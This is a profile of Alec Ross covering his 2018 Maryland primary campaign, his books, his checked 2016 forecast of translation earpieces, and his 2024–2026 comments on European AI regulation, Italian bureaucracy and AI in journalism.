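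In Maryland Matters' *Alec Ross Brews Unconventional Pick for Running Mate*, Ross described the contest as "1968 vs. 1998 vs. 2018" and said he and Verratti were the only candidates offering a new vision. The reporter questioned whether they had enough experience of governing and whether two white candidates of the same generation were diverse enough for Democratic voters. Ross answered that they could match anyone's experience in the executive branch, and that Verratti would be the first openly gay person elected to statewide office in Maryland.

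Kevin Kamenetz, one of the leading Democrats in the race, died suddenly on 10 May. His running mate, Valerie Ervin, took his place but withdrew on 12 June, two weeks before the primary, according to the Maryland Manual. Votes for their ticket still counted. The totals below come from the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2018 Gubernatorial Primary Election results for Governor / Lt. Governor* and Ballotpedia's *Maryland gubernatorial and lieutenant gubernatorial election, 2018 (June 26 Democratic primary)*.

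| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Jealous | 231,895 | 39.6% |
| Rushern Baker | 171,697 | 29.3% |
| Jim Shea | 48,647 | 8.3% |
| Krish Vignarajah | 48,042 | 8.2% |
| Richard Madaleno | 34,184 | 5.8% |
| Valerie Ervin (withdrawn) | 18,851 | 3.2% |
| Alec Ross | 13,780 | 2.4% |
| Ralph Jaffe | 9,405 | 1.6% |
| James Jones | 9,188 | 1.6% |

Ross finished seventh of nine candidates, about 5,000 votes behind Ervin, who had already withdrawn. Ballotpedia leaves Ervin out of its results, which puts Ross sixth.

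Ross may have lost because Democrats who wanted a newcomer had several to choose from, and his emphasis on technology and the future did not set him apart enough. The vote totals are consistent with this but cannot confirm it. It is a more likely explanation than his lack of electoral experience, which is not enough to account for the result. Jealous, the winner, had led the civil rights organisation the NAACP but had never held elected office, and neither had Shea or Vignarajah. Vignarajah, who like Ross had worked in the Obama administration, won more than three times as many votes as he did.

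Ross returned to Maryland politics in 2023, when Governor Wes Moore, the Democrat who had succeeded Hogan, appointed him to the Maryland Economic Council. The council advises the state on its economy, so Ross could argue for the kind of skills and business policies he had campaigned on, but he had no power to carry them out.

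## Three books and his public statements on AI

### The Industries of the Future

Ross's first book, *The Industries of the Future*, came out in February 2016 and became a New York Times bestseller. He had grown up in West Virginia, where mining and factory jobs disappeared while other places grew rich from globalisation and the internet. He wanted to work out which industries would drive the next 20 years and who would lose out this time.

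Ross began with robots, most of which still did manual, repetitive work. He expected that better mathematical models and cloud robotics, which lets machines share what they learn over a network, would let robots do less predictable tasks that require some thought. That would put service jobs at risk as well as factory jobs. He cited Japan's use of robots to care for old people as an early example. He also thought poorer countries might skip some earlier stages and adopt robots, much as many had gone straight to mobile phones.

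The next three industries all depended on code of some kind. Reading the genetic code would help doctors detect and treat disease earlier, though Ross warned that not everyone would live longer as a result. Turning money into code would let strangers trade without a bank. The same connections would expose companies and governments to attack, so he expected cybersecurity to grow quickly. Data, the fifth industry, would be the raw material of the information age, as land had been for farming and iron for industry. He believed open societies that gave women full opportunities would gain most from all five industries, a view similar to the one behind his work on internet freedom.

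Tara Sonenshine, who had been an under secretary at the State Department while Ross was there, recommended the book in the New York Journal of Books as a good place to start for readers who wanted to prosper in a fast-changing economy. Evgeny Morozov, already a critic of Ross's diplomacy, attacked him in a Baffler essay called *They Made Him a Moron*.

Stephen Cave made a more useful criticism in the Financial Times, pointing out that Ross had picked industries that already had plenty of coverage and investment, and that "rarely can the future be predicted by extending current trajectories". Ross's treatment of AI supports this criticism. He gave AI no chapter of its own and discussed it mainly as a way to improve robots and analyse data. Ten years later, AI matters more than any of the five industries he chose, and he spends much of his time on stage talking about it.

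### The translation earpiece

Ross made a forecast precise enough to check in *The Language Barrier Is About to Fall*, which the Wall Street Journal published on 29 January 2016, shortly before the book came out. He recalled carrying a pocket dictionary abroad and described how Google Translate, then available in 90 languages, had replaced it. In ten years, he wrote, "a small earpiece will whisper what is being said to you" in your own language, almost as the other person speaks. That put the deadline at the end of January 2026, although The Independent's *Language barriers may be consigned to history by earpiece gadget* gave it as 2025.

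Ross said the translated voice would sound like the person speaking rather than like Apple's assistant Siri, because engineers would measure the frequency, intensity and other properties of that person's voice, according to Electronic Design's *Machine translators poised to climb Tower of Babel* (2016). People would be able to converse in dozens of languages. His most ambitious example, in *Using Technology to Master the Tower of Babel* (2016), is a dinner party where eight guests speak eight languages and each hears only the one they want. The only delay would be the time sound takes to travel.

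Apple and Google both released earphone translation in the last months before the deadline:

| Ross's forecast | Apple's AirPods, from September 2025 | Google Translate, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in an earpiece | Yes, with certain AirPods and a recent iPhone | Yes, with any headphones and an Android phone, as a trial in three countries |
| Almost no delay | Short delay | Short delay |
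| The speaker's own voice | No | Partly: it tries to keep the speaker's tone, emphasis and pace |
| Dozens of languages | Nine by the end of 2025 | More than 70 |

He was right about the product and very nearly right about the date. Imitating the speaker's voice had also become possible. Google's Pixel 10 phone could do it on translated calls from August 2025. His clearest mistake was about the delay. The main verb in a German sentence can come at the end, so a human or machine translator often has to wait before starting the English sentence, and better engineering can shorten that wait but not remove it.

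Ross's forecast looks even better when compared with the objections to it. *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?* (2016) gave four reasons to think he was wrong, the first being that people had been promising machine translation for more than half a century. It also compared machine translation to nuclear fusion and self-driving cars. By 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several US cities, so a long run of failed promises was poor evidence against two of the three technologies, machine translation and self-driving cars.

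Ross's prediction was better than his reasoning. According to The Conversation's *Could the language barrier actually fall within the next 10 years*, he argued that technological progress was exponential and that the remaining advances would come with time. Later in 2016 Google replaced its translation system with one built on neural networks, and the improvement came largely from that change of method. Extending a trend gave the right answer here, but Cave's warning still applies to the method. Ross's subtitle also promised that the earpieces would "help knit the world closer together", but by 2025 he was teaching business students how to cope with sanctions and rival powers.

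### The Raging 2020s

In *The Raging 2020s*, published in September 2021, Ross turned from industries to the social contract, by which he means the balance of rights and duties between companies, governments and citizens. He argued that for about 150 years companies had shaped daily life, governments had restrained companies, and citizens had chosen their governments, but that this balance had broken down.

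His explanation starts with companies. From the 1970s, executives increasingly accepted the economist Milton Friedman's view that their duty was to shareholders, and companies spent more of their profits on dividends and share buybacks. Unions shrank, so workers had less power to claim a share of those profits. Multinationals moved profits to tax havens, and governments weakened by the lost revenue left more public problems to companies. Some technology firms became so large that they needed something like a foreign policy. Ross feared that if open societies could not repair the arrangement, closed and authoritarian ones would look more attractive. He had made much the same contrast between open and closed societies in 2011, but now he saw private companies as part of the problem.

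Ross wanted to keep capitalism but make companies answer to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. He also wanted workers to regain bargaining power, and governments to become more competent and collect the taxes they were owed.

There is good reason to doubt that companies would do their part voluntarily. In 2019, 181 American chief executives pledged to serve all these groups. The Harvard law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whose approval had been given for the pledge, and reported in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that almost none of those that replied had put it to their board. Executives who expected to run their companies differently would probably have sought the board's approval. If pledges are this weak, Ross's plan depends on laws and taxes, which must come from governments he considered too weak.

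### Europe as an "economic colony"

Ross applied these ideas to AI in *Patetico il ruolo dell’Europa sull’Ai*, an interview with the Italian website Creatori di futuro. The interview probably dates from early 2024, because the interviewer remarked that the chipmaker Nvidia had quadrupled in value in a year.

Ross called Europe's preference for regulating AI over developing it "pathetic and embarrassing". He agreed that there should be reasonable rules, but said that to avoid becoming an economic colony of the United States and China, Europe needed fewer lawyers, politicians, philosophers and bureaucrats writing strategies, and more entrepreneurs, engineers and venture capitalists. He compared the situation to a football match between an American team and a Chinese one, in which Europe had chosen to be the referee, who can influence the result but never win.

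Ross was a board partner at a venture capital firm, so he was recommending more people in his own line of work. The comparison was a little unfair, since the French company Mistral had been building large language models since 2023, but it fairly described the difference in scale. Ross put that year's AI investment at $65 billion in the United States and $35 billion in China.

His view of China now looks wrong. He told the interviewer that the Chinese disliked large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because they were hard to censor, and that the government would restrict whatever it could not control. By December 2026, despite censorship, Chinese companies were making the best models that anyone could download and run, although these were still some months behind the leading American ones.

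Ross was also optimistic about AI's economic effects. He cited research suggesting that widespread use of AI could add 1.5 percent a year to productivity growth for a decade and raise world output by almost $7 trillion, or, in a better case, add 2.9 percent a year. He thought gains on this scale justified the investment even without any help AI might give with climate change or longer lives. Other economists disagreed sharply with these forecasts. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. He assumed that AI would profitably take over only about 5 percent of tasks, which looks low after the progress of the past two years, but the gap between the estimates shows how uncertain the economic effects were when Ross gave his answer.

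In the rest of the interview, his views were closer to those in *The Raging 2020s*. He said that small and medium-sized firms paid a larger share of their profits in tax than Google, Apple or Meta, because they lacked the "armies of lawyers and accountants" needed to move earnings abroad. He wanted the three giants to pay their fair share before any discussion of breaking them up. He said that China offered its people stability in return for total state surveillance, while California's companies did their own surveillance and sold addictive products, and he admitted to being hooked himself. He wanted Europe to reject both models and develop AI under its own social contract.

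Ross did not explain how Europe could do that with so few rules. European companies left to compete freely with Californian ones would have good reason to copy their products. If Europeans want AI that is less intrusive or less addictive, regulators have to write and enforce rules that require it.

### Data centres and physical AI

The Italian magazine Startmag interviewed Ross for its issue *L'era delle macchine pensanti* ("The era of thinking machines"), which went to press in October 2025. The contents page lists the interview under a title that translates as "Put out fires or power data centres? The dilemma of the future". The magazine's editor, Michele Guerriero, introduced the issue with concerns about the water, energy and raw materials that data centres consume.

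In the same issue, Alessio Butti, the Italian government's under-secretary for innovation, took a more favourable view of regulation than Ross. He said that the EU's AI Act and Italy's own AI law, passed that September, gave investors a clear and reliable framework, and cited new data centres from Amazon and Microsoft as evidence. Companies value being able to plan, but they build data centres for many reasons, including land, power and customers, so the rules may not have attracted these investments.

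Butti and Ross agreed more about where Italy could compete. Butti named manufacturing and robotics, where quality counts. Ross soon made a similar case for physical AI, which acts in the material world through robots and other machines. In June 2026 he spoke in Bologna at a festival run by the newspaper la Repubblica. Fanpage's *All’Italia serve il quarto tipo di intelligenza artificiale* describes physical AI as the "fourth type" in his theory, and opens with the example of the robots in Walmart's warehouses, which come from Abruzzo in central Italy.

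"Fourth" probably refers to a sequence that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, popularised in 2025: AI that recognises things, AI that generates text and images, AI that acts as an agent on a computer, and AI that controls machines, or physical AI. Italy has no company to rival the American leaders in generative or agentic AI, but many Italian firms design and export industrial machinery, and their engineers know how factories work. Physical AI is therefore a sensible place for Italy to start.

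One good example from Abruzzo does not show how much Italy would earn. A robot's value increasingly lies in its software, and a factory can build the machine while a company elsewhere owns the software and collects most of the profit. Ross identified part of the problem himself. La Repubblica's headline, *In Italia i talenti ci sono, ma lavorano all'estero*, gives his view that Italy has talented people but they work abroad. Alessandro Aresu, a geopolitical analyst on the same panel, wanted people to discuss infrastructure as well as algorithms.

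### The Italian Dream

A few weeks later, the Milan publisher Feltrinelli published Ross's third book, *The Italian Dream*. Its subtitle, *Riprendersi il futuro*, means "taking back the future". Ross starts from the contradiction that foreigners dream of Italy while Italians struggle to imagine a dream of their own, as OssolaNews' *L'Italian Dream esiste già, ma non verrà da guru e politica* (2026) summarizes it. He does not expect gurus or politicians to supply that dream. He blames the country's stagnation on a loss of confidence more than on structural limits. According to Globalist's *L'Italia ha bisogno di un sogno* (2026), he identifies distrust as the main obstacle and proposes a model based on innovation, ambition and creativity.

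Confidence can affect an economy. In the earlier interview, Ross blamed two decades of weak Italian growth partly on high savings that sat in bank accounts instead of going into companies. People who expect little from their country's future tend to save and wait, or to emigrate if they are young.

But low confidence may be a result of stagnation as much as a cause. Italy has one of the oldest populations in the world and a public debt larger than its annual output. An engineer who moves to Munich for a higher salary may have plenty of ambition. Families that keep their money in the bank may have few good ways to invest it in young Italian firms. To show that confidence matters more than these limits, Ross would need cases where growth followed a change in attitudes while the limits stayed the same.

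### Bureaucracy at Cernobbio

Ross himself put much more weight on a structural limit, Italy's bureaucracy, when he spoke on 4 September 2026 at the Ambrosetti Forum, an annual meeting of business and political leaders at Cernobbio on Lake Como. He said that being an entrepreneur in Italy was like running a marathon with a rucksack full of stones, and that each new rule added another stone. OglioPoNews' *Ross* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had visited more than 100 countries and that Italy's bureaucracy was "totally exaggerated".

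He wanted Italy to stop adding rules and find the courage to abolish "stupid" and outdated ones. He also argued that professionals who earned their living from complicated regulations had too much influence over the country and should lose some of their power. This is in tension with the book he was promoting, because if bureaucracy holds founders back that much, more confidence will not get them far until it is reduced.

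Ross was speaking at the press conference for a study of high-tech investment and Italian competitiveness, which the forum's organiser, the consultancy TEHA, had produced with Amazon. He said he spoke as an investor as well as a professor and researcher. Amazon and investors both stand to gain from lighter regulation, so he was not neutral. His complaint about Italian bureaucracy could still be right, and many Italian business owners would share it. As a candidate in Maryland, he had criticised the state for favouring companies like Amazon over smaller ones.

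His call to cut rules is partly compatible with *The Raging 2020s*. He had already said that large companies avoid tax because they can afford lawyers and accountants whom small firms cannot. Complicated rules give the same advantage to anyone who can pay for advice, so a simpler system could help small firms most and make tax avoidance harder. A government can also have fewer rules and enforce them better, which would suit the competent state he wanted in 2021.

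Ross named no rules to cut in his reported remarks at Cernobbio. Abolishing a duplicate permit would fit his 2021 book, but weakening protection for warehouse workers, or the reporting rules that help tax inspectors follow profits abroad, would contradict it. Without a test for telling a stupid rule from a useful one, his position could support either kind of cut. Large companies have the most resources to lobby over which rules go.

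The EU had by then moved somewhat closer to his position on AI. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). American and Chinese companies selling in Europe get the same extra time as European ones, so the delay does little by itself to create European competitors in AI.

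### AI and journalism

Ross also discussed the press at Cernobbio, where speakers worried that AI was helping false news spread and that algorithms were feeding extremism. His reassuring answer, the headline of Zazoom's *I giornalisti italiani hanno basi culturali profonde e solide* (2026), was that Italian journalists have deep and solid cultural foundations, an advantage their colleagues elsewhere lack. A good education helps reporters recognise fabricated stories, but it does much less about the algorithms that decide what readers see.

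He returned to the subject in Milan on 3 December, at a conference on the future of publishing organised by TEHA and the newspaper group QN Media. "I fear natural stupidity more than artificial intelligence," he began. He was joking about publishing, so the remark isn't evidence of how he rates the risk of an AI catastrophe.

He then said that AI could be either a bicycle or a wheelchair for journalism. Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale può essere la bicicletta o la sedia a rotelle* (2026) explains that AI can help journalists do their work or limit their abilities, depending on how they use it. The bicycle recalls Steve Jobs, who liked to call the computer a bicycle for the mind. The wheelchair is a poor image because a wheelchair gives its user more freedom to move, but Ross's point is reasonable. A reporter who uses AI to search 10,000 pages of court records can do something new, while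 one who lets it write every story may gradually lose the ability to write or check one.

Figures presented at the conference give some support to his claim that AI is not the press's real problem. Sales of traditional Italian newspapers fell from 5.9 million to 1.2 million between 2005 and 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Social networks and video platforms are the main source of news for 44 percent of Italians aged 18 to 24. Ross also has a stake in the industry because he joined the board of Il Sole 24 Ore's publisher.

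His comparison covers only AI's effect on journalists, but publishers also have to worry about its effect on readers. Someone who gets the news from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper that reported it, see its advertisements or pay for a subscription, so a newsroom could use AI as Ross recommends and still run out of money.
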